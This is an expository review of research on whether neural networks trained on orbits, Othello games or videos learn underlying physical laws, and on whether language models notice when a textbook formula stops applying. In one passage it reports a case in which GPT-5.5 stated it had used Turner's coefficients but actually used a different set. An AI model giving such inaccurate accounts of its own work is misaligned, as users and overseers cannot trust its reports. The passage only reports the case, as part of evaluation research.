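In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns the law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of between half and five times the Sun's mass. They recorded the planets' positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, spanning 100 astronomical units (100 times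 the distance from the Earth to the Sun). They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of these data to predict which bins came next.

It did this very well in solar systems that were not in its training data. Its R², the share of the variation in position that its predictions accounted for, was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is. Its error was still about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, when it was predicting from its own earlier predictions.

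### The inductive bias probe

These scores would be the same for a network that had learned ellipses and one that had learned forces. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the network a new task with only a few examples, so that its answers would depend largely on its inductive bias. A network with a world model of masses, positions and velocities should favour functions of those quantities.

Their test, the inductive bias probe, has four steps:

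1. Choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every input. For orbits, the state consists of the masses of the planet and the star, their relative position and their relative velocity.
2. Create many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset, and let all the copies predict answers for the same new inputs.
4. Compare the answers for pairs of inputs. Two inputs in the same state should get the same answer from any given copy, while two inputs in different states should often get different answers.

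The probe measures only whether the network treats inputs as alike when the world model does. It does not score the copies' answers as right or wrong, because the examples allow more than one answer.

Two orbits are seldom in exactly the same state, so for orbits the researchers used a graded version. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples, in which the answers were linear functions of the state. For inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, they then calculated

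I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −average over datasets D of [m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ)]²

where m_D(x) is the answer for x from the copy trained on dataset D. A value near zero means that the copies treat the two inputs alike. The researchers compared these values with those of an "oracle", a simple model that learned from the true states. The network's values did not follow the oracle's. It gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

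This comparison favoured the oracle in one respect, because the oracle received the planet's mass and the network had almost no way to infer it from the positions. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, for the same reason that a heavy stone and a light one fall together. But the researchers also trained a transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses can be inferred from the positions because the lighter body moves on the larger orbit. This transformer still did poorly, even when the researchers made the task easier by giving it two of the answers for each orbit and asking for the rest.

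### Five formulas for one force

The researchers also tested the network on force directly. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them. They fine-tuned the network on the forces at 1% of the recorded points on the orbits of the Sun's eight planets, then had it predict the forces at the other points. Its predictions were poor. An oracle that knew the true states and used the two most similar labelled points did well, so the 1% sample contained enough information to predict the other forces.

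They then fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of other solar systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression automatically searches for a formula that is both short and accurate. They repeated the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions.

| Sample | Strength of the force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
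| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three don't contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times when it was run on the oracle's predictions.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the samples were drawn at random from the predictions of the same, unchanged network. If those predictions follow no short formula, a search for one will return whatever happens to fit each sample best. The table is therefore good evidence that the network's forces followed no simple law, but weak evidence that it had learned five separate ones. Vafa also told MIT that the study tested only whether such models have so far moved from good predictions to world models, not whether they can.

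### Othello boards with the same legal moves

The probe is easier to interpret for Othello, because two boards are either identical or not. Li and colleagues had already shown that one can read the board from inside a transformer trained on lists of moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network relies on the board when it learns something new. They trained five types of network on 20 million games, after which the transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time. They then labelled each board 0 or 1 at random and fine-tuned copies of the networks on 100 examples at a time.

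On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game made the network worse at telling boards apart.

The researchers suspected that the trained network was grouping boards by their legal next moves. Its scores fit this explanation, at 0.46 for distinguishing boards that allowed the same moves and 0.63 for distinguishing those that allowed different ones. All five types of network showed such a gap. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This is a reasonable result of training only on the next move, though two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later in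 the game.

Despite the low scores, the pretrained transformer had useful but incomplete knowledge of the board. In another test, it correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started from scratch. Networks that did better on the probe also tended to do better on tasks like this one.

### Language models and an unnamed force

In a small experiment described in an appendix, Vafa and colleagues tested three language models that reason before answering: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a star. Ten of the positions came with an "outcome", and the model had to predict the outcomes for the rest. The researchers did not tell the models that the outcomes were the strengths of the gravitational force. Most of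 the predictions were poor.

Someone who suspected an inverse-square law could solve this problem with a calculator. In the researchers' example, the star is at the origin. The outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at (−26.06, −7.01) and 2.909 × 10⁻⁵ at (−26.04, −7.08). Multiplying each outcome by the squared distance from the star gives 0.02118 and 0.02119, which are equal to within the rounding of the coordinates. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the outcome should be 0.02118/656.5, or 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

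Newton's law must appear many times in the text these models learned from. The models may not have recognized that it applied, or they may have recognized it and then made mistakes over hundreds of calculations. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also tested models from 2025, which their developers have since replaced with much stronger ones.

### How the network receives positions

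*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply from researchers at Stanford University, attributes part of the orbit network's failure to the way it received its data. The network treated each of the 7,000 bins as a separate word, so before training, bin 3,500 was no more similar to bin 3,501 than to bin 1. The network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours.

They examined the published network and found that it had only partly learned a map of the coordinates. They used a weighted sum of the numbers representing each bin to predict the bin's true coordinate, and the best fit had an R² of only about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using these predictions, it appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map can't calculate distances reliably, so it can't calculate a force that depends on 1/r² either.

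In a simpler experiment with points oscillating along a line, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the amount of data D. The shortfall, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, so doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. With V at 7,000, adding data helped less and less, but reducing V to 128 greatly improved the map.

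The network can also be given the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that grew as the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, until the planet fell into the star or flew off into space. They largely fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from imperfect positions. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

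### Two past positions or a hundred

Even this improved network learned the elliptical shape of orbits rather than the forces that produce them. It represented forces accurately only when Liu and colleagues limited how many past positions it could use.

In Newtonian mechanics, two positions are enough. If they are a short time Δt apart, then

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

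In these simulations, every star had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's current position. A network given two past positions can therefore make a good prediction by working out the force.

A network with more past positions can instead fit a curve. If the star is at the origin, every point (x, y) on a planet's ellipse satisfies

r = p − e₁x − e₂y

where r is the distance from the star. The three constants p, e₁ and e₂ determine the size, shape and direction of the ellipse. Three past positions are enough to find them, and further positions help to average out errors. Nothing in this calculation involves a force.

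To see which method the networks used, Liu and colleagues tried to estimate both sets of quantities from weighted sums of the networks' internal activity. The table shows how accurate the estimates were, as approximate R² values.

| Past positions available | Force | Dimensions and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The weighted sums left only 0.1% of the variation in the force unexplained with 2 past positions, and about 10% with 100. Between these extremes, one pattern changed gradually into the other.

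The network with 100 past positions also made better predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which affects an ellipse fitted to many points less than a force calculated from two. Choosing between these networks by accuracy would therefore select the one that had learned Kepler's model. This is evidence against treating good prediction as proof that a network has found the law behind the data. But ellipses described every orbit in those data perfectly, so the network could predict them without learning the law of gravity.

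The study does not show that the same remedy would work on the original problem. The stars in the simulations by Vafa and colleagues had different masses. Two positions are enough to calculate how fast a planet is moving, but a third is needed to calculate how strongly the star pulls on it, so a network limited to two positions could not have predicted those orbits accurately. Liu and colleagues also used a single planet and a single time interval, and they did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks.

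### Building in the laws of motion

Another way to get Newton's law out of a network is to build more of his physics into it. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) did this with NASA's data on the real solar system, using the positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons (31 bodies) every half hour from 1980 to 2013.

In their system, a small neural network calculates a force for each pair of bodies from the distance and direction between them. The program then adds up the forces on each body and divides the total by an adjustable number to get the body's acceleration. This is Newton's second law, with the adjustable number as the mass. The program also makes the two forces in every pair equal and opposite, which is his third law. During training, the program rotates the solar system at random so that the network does not treat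 any direction as special. The network therefore only has to learn how strongly bodies pull on each other, because the program already specifies how a force changes a body's motion.

The researchers then used symbolic regression to find a formula for the learned forces. Of more than 100 million candidates, Newton's law of gravity had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. When they replaced the network with this formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network, whose predictions began to drift after several months. The mass estimates remained least accurate for bodies that barely affect the others, such as small moons.

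*Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories* (2019) built less than this into its algorithm, which learned from simulated orbits of five planets and the dwarf planet Ceres. The algorithm contained a general principle of mechanics, under which a single function determines each position from the two before it, but not Newton's laws of motion or his law of gravity. It then correctly predicted new orbits, such as that of a device launched from the Earth's orbit at a higher speed. Like the experiments of Liu and colleagues, this suggests that it helps to restrict a system to laws that act from one moment to the next.

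### What the methods can show

These studies used different methods, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The inductive bias probe measures which assumptions a network relies on when it learns a new task. A network could fail the probe even if it calculates forces internally, because fine-tuning on a few examples may not use those calculations.

Reading a quantity from a network's activity has the opposite weakness, since the network may not use that quantity. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method reveals only implicit knowledge, and that they had to know in advance what to look for. Even the network with two past positions can't be relying only on the short-interval formula if it predicts the closest passes to the star well. In the smallest and most elongated orbits in their simulations, the planet passes 0.1 units from the star. The formula's acceleration term there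 is 4 units, although the whole orbit is only 1 unit long.

Experimenters could settle the matter by altering the internal activity that represents the force and checking whether the predicted path bends accordingly, as Li and colleagues did with Othello boards. They could also give the planet a sudden push halfway through its orbit, which would put it on a new ellipse. A network that fits one ellipse to all the past positions would predict the wrong path until enough of the old positions had dropped out of its input, whereas a network that works from the current force and velocity would recover almost at once.

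Lemos and colleagues don't face this problem, because their program calculates every acceleration from the learned forces. But the network uses these forces because its designers decided that there would be forces, what they would do and which part of the system would calculate them. Their study is strong evidence that a network can find an unknown force law within a known theory of motion, but not that it can find the theory itself.

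### No boundary in the data

None of these results shows whether a network can learn where Kepler's ellipses fail, because Vafa and colleagues left out the forces between planets to save computation, which made each orbit an exact ellipse. Defenders of the compression argument can accept this result, since a correction to the ellipses would not have improved any prediction. But they can't easily explain why the network did so badly at learning forces, since its data covered a wide range of distances and star masses.

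If the simulation had included the forces between planets, the network would have had a boundary to learn. In the real solar system, Jupiter's pull moves Saturn ahead of or behind its expected position by up to 0.8 degrees, in a cycle lasting about 900 years. At Saturn's distance, 0.8 degrees is about 0.13 astronomical units, or nine of the simulation's bins, so the network could have detected the shift. Detecting the other planets' effect on Mercury would have been much harder, because they take well over a thousand years to turn its orbit by the width of one bin.

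The simulated data also contained no case where Newton's law fails. NASA's data include one, the extra 43 arcseconds a century in the advance of Mercury's perihelion, but this adds up to only 13 arcseconds over the 30 years that Lemos and colleagues used for training. The relativistic correction to the Sun's pull on Mercury is about one part in ten million, far too small to notice when the masses are off by 1.6% on average. Lemos and colleagues write that their formula should hold at any scale because it is correct, and that it could model galaxies, but nothing in their data supports this. If one applies Newton's law to the visible matter in galaxies, the outer stars should move much more slowly than they do. Most astronomers think that unseen matter is responsible, but some have proposed changing the law.

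One earlier study used enough data for the failure at Mercury to matter. In *Machine Learning for Discovering Effective Interaction Kernels between Celestial Bodies from Ephemerides*, Zhong, Miller and Maggioni (2021) took 500 years of NASA's daily positions for the Sun, the planets and the Moon, and trained their method on the first 450 years. They assumed the force between two bodies depends only on their distance apart, and fitted a separate flexible curve for each pair. They did not assume an inverse-square law, or even that bodies have masses. The table shows the advance of Mercury's perihelion in each case.

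| Source of the orbit | Advance in arcseconds a century |
|---|---|
| NASA's data | 576.6 |
| Learned forces | 567.3 |
| Approximate relativistic equations | 569.5 |
| Newton's law | 533.4 |

The learned forces account for 34 of the 43 arcseconds that Newton's law misses. The relativistic equations should account for nearly all 43, but under the same procedure they account for only 36, so the calculation probably has errors of several arcseconds. For Mars, the learned forces do slightly worse than Newton's law.

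This shows that a flexible method can compensate for most of an established law's error even when no one has specified that the law is wrong. But the method produces only a set of curves. In relativity, the correction to Newton's law depends on how the bodies move as well as on the distance between them. The curve for Mercury would therefore be wrong for a comet passing at the same distance from the Sun but at a different speed. The curves also don't show where Newton's law is accurate enough to use. Someone would have to compare them with the law to find out, as Zhong and colleagues did.

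### Physical laws in video models

Networks that generate video also have to predict how things move. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2025), Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained such networks on simulated clips of simple objects moving and colliding according to classical mechanics. The networks generated accurate motion inside their training range but failed outside it, and neither larger networks nor more data solved the problem. They tended to imitate the most similar training clip. Colour had the most influence on which clip they imitated, followed by size, speed and shape, although colour has no effect on how an object moves.

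*World Models* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar conclusion. Video models learn regularities that usually accompany physical behaviour, such as that objects fall and liquids flow, but nothing forces their videos to obey physical laws. The survey leaves open whether watching videos can be enough, or whether a system must also act on the world and observe the results. A model can follow a law closely even if nothing forces it to, so one has to measure how large its errors are.

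Kang and colleagues also tested the edge of the training range rather than a physical boundary, since the same laws held on both sides. Ordinary videos do contain physical boundaries. Without air, a dropped ball falls ½gt², or 4.9 metres in the first second. A steel ball falls almost that far in air, but a table-tennis ball falls only about 4.1 metres, because air resistance soon becomes comparable to its weight. An experimenter could train a video model on clips of both balls falling short distances and test it on longer drops. If the model had learned only ½gt², its errors would be much larger for the table-tennis ball.

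## Do language models notice when a formula no longer applies?

Unlike the networks trained on simulated orbits, language models are trained on text that describes both where many formulas hold and where they fail. Ran and colleagues tested whether models use this knowledge by giving them problems in which a change to one condition makes a familiar formula wrong.

### Four versions of each problem

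The researchers took their 72 mechanisms from textbooks and research papers, and two of them separately checked each formula and its limits against the source. For each mechanism, they generated 20 sets of numbers. For each set, they wrote an inside version of the problem, where the standard formula holds, an outside version, where it fails, and two variants of the outside version:

- The warning version adds a sentence to the outside version saying that the standard treatment doesn't hold, but not what replaces it.
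- The formula version adds a sentence to the outside version that gives the correct formula.

In the carbon dioxide problem, for example, little changes between the versions. At a concentration C₀ of 280 parts per million, each extra part per million adds about S = 0.0191 watts per square metre of heating. The standard formula treats this rate as constant, so the added heating at concentration C is S(C − C₀). For a rise to 290 parts per million, it gives 0.191 watts per square metre, which is less than 2% above the correct value of 0.188.

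For a doubling to 560, the straight line gives 0.0191 × 280, or 5.35. The true heating grows with the logarithm of the concentration, as k ln(C/C₀). This curve's slope at C₀ is k/C₀, which must equal the straight line's slope of 0.0191, so k is 0.0191 × 280, or 5.35. The true heating from a doubling is then 5.35 × ln 2, or 3.71, so the straight line's answer is 44% too high. The problem supplies every number needed for the correct answer, but the solver has to know or work out that the relationship is logarithmic.

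The table gives four other examples.

| Quantity | The standard formula fails when | Standard answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow melted by a given amount of heat | the snow starts below 0°C, so some heat goes into warming it | 38.9 mm | 28.2 mm |
| Radiation passing through an absorbing layer | it arrives from all directions instead of one | 178 W/m² | 136 W/m² |
| Settling speed of a fine particle | the particle is about as small as the distance air molecules travel between collisions | 4.16 μm/s | 7.16 μm/s |
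| Width of a spectral line | the pressure is so low that the motion of the molecules matters more than their collisions | 0.415 MHz | 18.0 MHz |

The models answered by writing a short program, which the researchers ran. Models could repair programs that crashed, and the researchers accepted answers within 5% of the correct value. Arithmetic mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain the models' errors.

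### Accuracy inside and outside the boundary

Ran and colleagues tested nine open models from five families, seven of them with thinking mode both off and on, for a total of 16 configurations. Every configuration was less accurate on the outside problems than on the inside ones, by 13 to 57 percentage points. These figures cover 69 mechanisms and leave out three that the researchers later reworded. With all 72, the gap ranges from 18 to 59 points.

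When the formula did not apply, between 32% and 69% of the models' wrong answers were within 2% of the value it gives. The models therefore often used the wrong formula but calculated correctly with it. Such errors are hard for a user to catch because the program runs, the units are right and the number looks reasonable.

The mechanism accounted for 44% of the variation in outside accuracy. The researchers found no sign that some subfields were harder than others. On seven mechanisms, every open model that could solve the inside version failed the outside version at least half the time. One of these mechanisms was estimating haze from sunlight when the Sun is near the horizon. If the atmosphere were flat, sunlight arriving 3 degrees above the horizon would pass through about 19 times as much air as sunlight from directly overhead. Because the Earth is curved, the true figure is about 15.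 Using the flat-atmosphere formula makes the haze look 21% thinner than it is.

### Judging and replacing

The warning and formula versions help distinguish failing to notice that the standard formula no longer applies from failing to replace it. A warning raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 8.4 points. Giving the correct formula closed most of the gap, leaving accuracy outside the standard formula's range between 8 points below and 14 points above accuracy inside it. Most of the models could therefore use the right formula but couldn't supply it, even when told they needed a different one.

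DeepSeek V4 Flash, run with thinking off, also had trouble judging whether the standard formula applied. When asked to state this alongside each solution, it labeled the formula invalid for 32% of the problems outside the formula's range and 6% of those inside it. Its verdicts were therefore somewhat informative, but they missed about two thirds of the cases where the formula failed. About half of its wrong answers to problems outside the range matched the standard formula's value, whether or not it had labeled the formula valid.

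In another experiment, Ran and colleagues had three models judge whether the formula was valid before solving the problem, then reminded them whenever they had judged it invalid. This changed accuracy by less than one point overall.

A third experiment suggests that a model needs more than access to the correct formula. It used the 17 mechanisms where stating the correct formula had raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 23% to 97%. With a handbook of 60 formulas, including the correct one, accuracy rose only to 54%. The model no longer had to recall the formula, but it still had to identify which one the problem required, and it failed almost half the time. Giving a model a reference book would therefore help, but less than telling it which formula to use.

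The same research group had seen models state one method and use another. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* describes a problem about smoke spreading from a source on a completely overcast night. The problem required Turner's coefficients, which GPT-5.5, with reasoning on, said it had used, but it used a different set. DeepSeek-V4-pro assumed that the air was stable because it was night, which fits the description of a heuristic used outside its domain. Night air is often stable because the ground cools under a clear sky and chills the air above it, but thick cloud prevents most of this cooling. Only 2 of 48 attempts at the problem succeeded.

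### Thinking mode

All the DeepSeek V4 Flash results above come from runs with thinking off, so they may be a poor guide to how such a model performs when it can reason at length. The evidence on this is easy to misread because it comes from two different sets of problems, the 72 mechanisms and 46 "regime traps" about the limits of textbook methods.

The table shows both results for the seven open models that ran with thinking off and on. The gap is inside accuracy minus outside accuracy on the mechanisms, in percentage points. The last two columns give accuracy on the traps. Qwen3.5-27B attempted all 46, and the others attempted 38 of them.

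| Model | Gap, thinking off | Gap, thinking on | Traps, thinking off | Traps, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 57.1 | 54.0 | 21.9% | 25.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.9 | 12.8 | 71.1% | 93.9% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 30.2 | 32.2 | 12.3% | 43.0% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 40.3 | 35.1 | 17.5% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 | 53.1 | 8.8% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.2 | 40.6 | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.5 | 21.8 | 67.4% | 73.9% |

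Thinking narrowed the gap for four models and widened it for three, but it raised the trap scores of all seven. A wider gap is therefore not evidence that thinking makes a model worse at handling boundaries, because the gap also widens when thinking helps more with the inside problems than with the outside ones. For example, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the traps from 8.8% to 28.9% and its accuracy on the original textbook problems from 27.2% to 54.4%, so the gap grew from 18 to 26 points.

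With thinking on, two frontier models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.5, scored 97.1% and 98.6% on the traps, with four and two failures in 138 attempts each. Both did slightly better on the traps than on the original problems. With thinking off, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored only 56.5% on the traps. The results with thinking on are good evidence that changing one condition does not reliably make language models fail.

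But Ran and colleagues report no results for these models on the 72 mechanisms with thinking on, and a high trap score doesn't guarantee a small gap there. With thinking on, Gemma 4 31B solved 94% of the traps, but its accuracy on the mechanisms still fell by 13 points outside the boundary. With thinking off, GPT-5.5 did as well on the traps as on the original problems, but its accuracy on the mechanisms fell by 12 points outside the boundary. The mechanisms may be harder because many of their replacement formulas are uncommon. We don't know how often GPT-5.5 would fail on them with thinking on.

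A model might do badly on any altered textbook problem, whether or not the alteration makes the usual method fail. To check for this, the researchers also wrote control traps, which change a geometric detail but leave the method valid. On a separate set of 54 regime traps, accuracy fell by 12.7 points more than on these controls (95% interval 4.4 to 21.3), so the models had some trouble specifically with boundaries. That trouble was less consistent than their trouble with the mechanisms. The researchers had decided in advance to count a configuration as having an established problem if it lost at least 20 points on the mechanisms and at least 15 points more on regime traps than on the controls. Of the 16 configurations, 15 met the first condition, but only Qwen3-8B with thinking on met both.

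Their earlier study sorted traps into six types and found that boundary traps were the hardest. Nine configurations of varying strength solved 42% of them overall. Reasoning narrowed the gap in solve rates between traps and original problems for every model tested with and without it, but did not close the gap.

### Rewarding correct answers

Training might help models that often fail outside a boundary. Ran and colleagues tested this by using reinforcement learning on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with thinking off. They divided 70 of the mechanisms into two groups, trained on one and tested on the other, then swapped the groups. In the simplest version, a program earned a reward if its answer was correct.

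This training made the models better at solving problems. On the 46 traps, Qwen3-8B rose from 2.2% to 16.8% and Qwen3.5-9B from 34.8% to 54.9%, about level with the much larger DeepSeek V4 Flash with thinking off. The improvement was smaller on outside problems whose mechanisms the models had not trained on, at least for the weaker model, Qwen3-8B, which gained only 2 to 9 points across the reward schemes.

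The researchers also measured how well the models distinguished problems inside a boundary from those outside it. They took the share of outside problems for which a model labeled the standard formula invalid and subtracted the same share for inside problems. A model that gave the same verdict on every problem would score zero. On the mechanisms that each model had learned to solve, training lowered this score by 9.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 15.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B. The decline for Qwen3-8B is barely distinguishable from chance, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 19.5 points.

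One possible explanation is that the models adopted a general formula for both sides of a boundary, such as the logarithmic one for every concentration of carbon dioxide. Training would then not reward them for keeping track of where the straight line fails. Losing that knowledge might not matter to someone who only wants the model's answers, but it would matter to someone who asked it to check a colleague's calculation.

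Training also changed Qwen3-8B's errors on problems outside the standard formula's range. For the mechanisms it trained on, the share of wrong answers that matched the formula's value rose from 30% to 75%. The two figures cover different sets of problems, since the trained model solved some that the original had failed. Training may have removed other kinds of mistake and left the misapplied formulas. The remaining errors were typically closer to the right value than before, so they might be harder to spot.

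### Rewarding correct judgements

In another version of the training, one fifth of the reward depended on whether the model judged the formula's validity correctly. Compared with training for answers alone, this raised the discrimination score on mechanisms absent from the training data by 25 points for Qwen3-8B and 55 points for Qwen3.5-9B. Models can therefore learn to judge validity, and carry that ability over to new formulas, if the training rewards it.

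There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers had required in advance that the two kinds of training produce accuracies within 3 points of each other, and their main analysis did not meet this condition. Second, the outside version in these templates moves one quantity across a boundary, often to an unusual value, so a model might learn to call a formula invalid whenever a number looks extreme, without working out the controlling ratio. Experimenters could test this by including problems with extreme values where the formula still holds, such as a very heavy spacecraft moving slowly.

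### Mechanisms that the models never solved

Before training, the researchers sampled 1,280 answers per mechanism from each model on outside problems. Qwen3-8B gave no correct answers for 14 mechanisms, and it failed to learn 13 of these in every version of reinforcement learning that started from the original model.

This is because reinforcement learning can only favour what a model already produces occasionally. Here, it compares the model's programs for each problem in groups of eight, and a group is useful only if some are right and some are wrong. When a fraction p of the model's programs are correct, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong ones is

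1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

This is about 4% for p = 0.5% and about 57% for p = 10%. In line with this, Qwen3-8B learned 6 of the 32 mechanisms where it started below 0.5%, and all 10 where it started above 10%.

The carbon dioxide problem was one of three mechanisms that Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral 3 8B never solved before further training. The logarithmic relationship is standard climate science, so these small models have probably seen it in their training text. Ran and colleagues note that their tests can't show whether a formula is missing from a model or present but not used. Qwen3.5-9B later learned to solve the problem through reinforcement learning.

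A few worked examples helped more than further reinforcement learning. The researchers chose 17 mechanisms that Qwen3-8B could rarely solve and randomly assigned each one zero, one, two or four examples before the same reinforcement learning. Each example was a program that the model itself had written when given the correct formula. Final accuracy on the outside problems was 61 points higher with examples than without. Repeating the experiment with Ministral 3 8B gave a similar difference of 50 points, but only three mechanisms had no examples, so chance could explain the result.

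Stating the formula in a sentence during training had little effect, raising final accuracy by 6.5 points compared with leaving it out (interval −9 to 20). This bears on the argument that language models can learn a formula's limits by reading about them. In this experiment, models learned much more from being shown how to use a formula than from being told it. But the experiment used only four training items for each mechanism, and a model may see an important formula thousands of times in pretraining.

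The researchers also tried distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The teacher was a copy of Qwen3-8B whose prompt contained the correct formula, while the student saw only the problem. On seven mechanisms that the student had never solved, its accuracy rose from 0% to 71%. The student's accuracy stayed at 0% when the teacher had the wrong formula.

### How far these results reach

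Most of the mechanisms come from one field, and the same group wrote both the mechanisms and the textbook traps. Many of the formulas are uncommon, so a score on them partly measures knowledge of atmospheric science. A model that fails to correct a sun photometer reading may still replace ½mv² when that formula no longer applies. The training experiments used only models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and larger models might respond differently.

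A model that succeeds on a template may also fail on the same physics worded differently. Ran and colleagues could trace one case, which involved the weight of water droplets making rising air in a cloud less buoyant. Every model trained on the template for this effect learned to solve it perfectly, but only 1 of 22 trained models solved a textbook problem about a thunderstorm that required the same correction. The researchers describe this as a single case, not a measurement of transfer, but it is a reason to write tests independently of the training problems.

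### Tests by other groups

Other benchmarks test the reverse skill of recognizing that an approximation is good enough. *PhySense* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 380 problems that a physicist can solve quickly with a principle such as symmetry. One group of 20 contains small added terms that have no important effect, to test whether models ignore them. A physicist likewise ignores the relativistic correction when calculating an airliner's kinetic energy.

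Another group tested language models on power counting, a way to work out which terms in a theory become important at large scales and which fade. Physicists use it to decide what an effective theory can leave out. The table shows how four reasoning models did.

| Model | Ignoring small terms | Ignoring small terms, with a hint | Power counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 10% |
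| o4-mini-high | 80% | 70% | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30% | 65% | 10% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 30% | 55% | 10% |

Each problem counts for 5 points, so small differences in score mean little. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost perfectly on one task and very badly on the other, although both involve deciding what to leave out. A single score for "choosing approximations" would not show this difference. The hint, which named the relevant principle, seems to have helped the two weaker models with the small terms, but hints made little difference across the whole benchmark. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may already be able to identify when to use a principle but often apply it wrongly.

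Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HARDMath2*, tested a more demanding version of the skill. Students and teachers in a graduate course at Harvard University wrote or adapted 211 problems, most of which have no simple exact solution, so the solver has to construct an approximation. One of them is

εy″ − xy′ + x³y = 0, with y(0) = A and y(1) = B

where ε is very small. The obvious first step is to drop the term that contains ε. The remaining equation has the solution y = Ae^(x³/3), which satisfies the condition at x = 0. But at x = 1 it gives about 1.40A, whatever value B has. The approximation therefore fails near x = 1, in a thin region called a boundary layer. There, y changes so steeply that εy″ is no longer small, however small ε is. The solver has to solve a different equation in this region and join the two results:

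y ≈ Ae^(x³/3) + (B − Ae^(1/3))e^(−(1−x)/ε)

Suppose ε = 0.01, A = 1 and B = 0. At x = 0.95, the extra term changes the answer by only 0.7%, but at x = 1 it cancels the first term. A solver has to find where the simple formula fails, identify which neglected term becomes important there and supply a replacement formula. The problem statement includes an instruction to look for an approximation, so it doesn't test whether a model would notice the need for one unprompted.

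The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking, solved 60.1% of the whole set and 77.8% of the boundary-layer problems. OpenAI's o3 solved 52.5% and 64.8%. Models without a thinking mode did far worse. GPT-4.1, for example, solved 7.4% and 1.4%. Models would do better on an ordinary exam, because the students had to write problems that an earlier Gemini model got wrong.

One of the students' methods was to disguise a well-known equation. For example, adding a steady drift makes a standard equation for a spreading population look less familiar, although it is the same equation seen by a moving observer. Models often failed to recognize it. Another method was to add a complicated term that equals zero for the correct solution. Models that could solve the original equation then guessed a different form of answer. In both cases the models seem to have relied on how the equation looked, as the novices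 in Chi, Feltovich and Glaser's study did with physics problems.

These scores come from models released by mid-2025. *HERMES* (2025) reports that two later models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 48 and 58 of the *HARDMath2* problems, respectively, with ordinary step-by-step prompting. Current models would probably score considerably higher, given how much thinking mode helped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on the traps.

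### Whether prompting is enough

In *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that physics depends on a kind of judgement that exam-style benchmarks rarely measure. In their view, models tend to use textbook approximations, such as the ideal gas law, without stating or checking the conditions under which they hold.

One of their examples is perturbation theory, a method for estimating how a small disturbance changes the energy of a quantum system. The method works if the disturbance connects two states only weakly compared with the difference between their energies. A language model may give the standard formula without checking this condition. In the Hubbard dimer of Nee and colleagues, a simple case, perturbation theory gives an approximate energy gap of 4t²/U, which applies only when 2|t| is much smaller than U.

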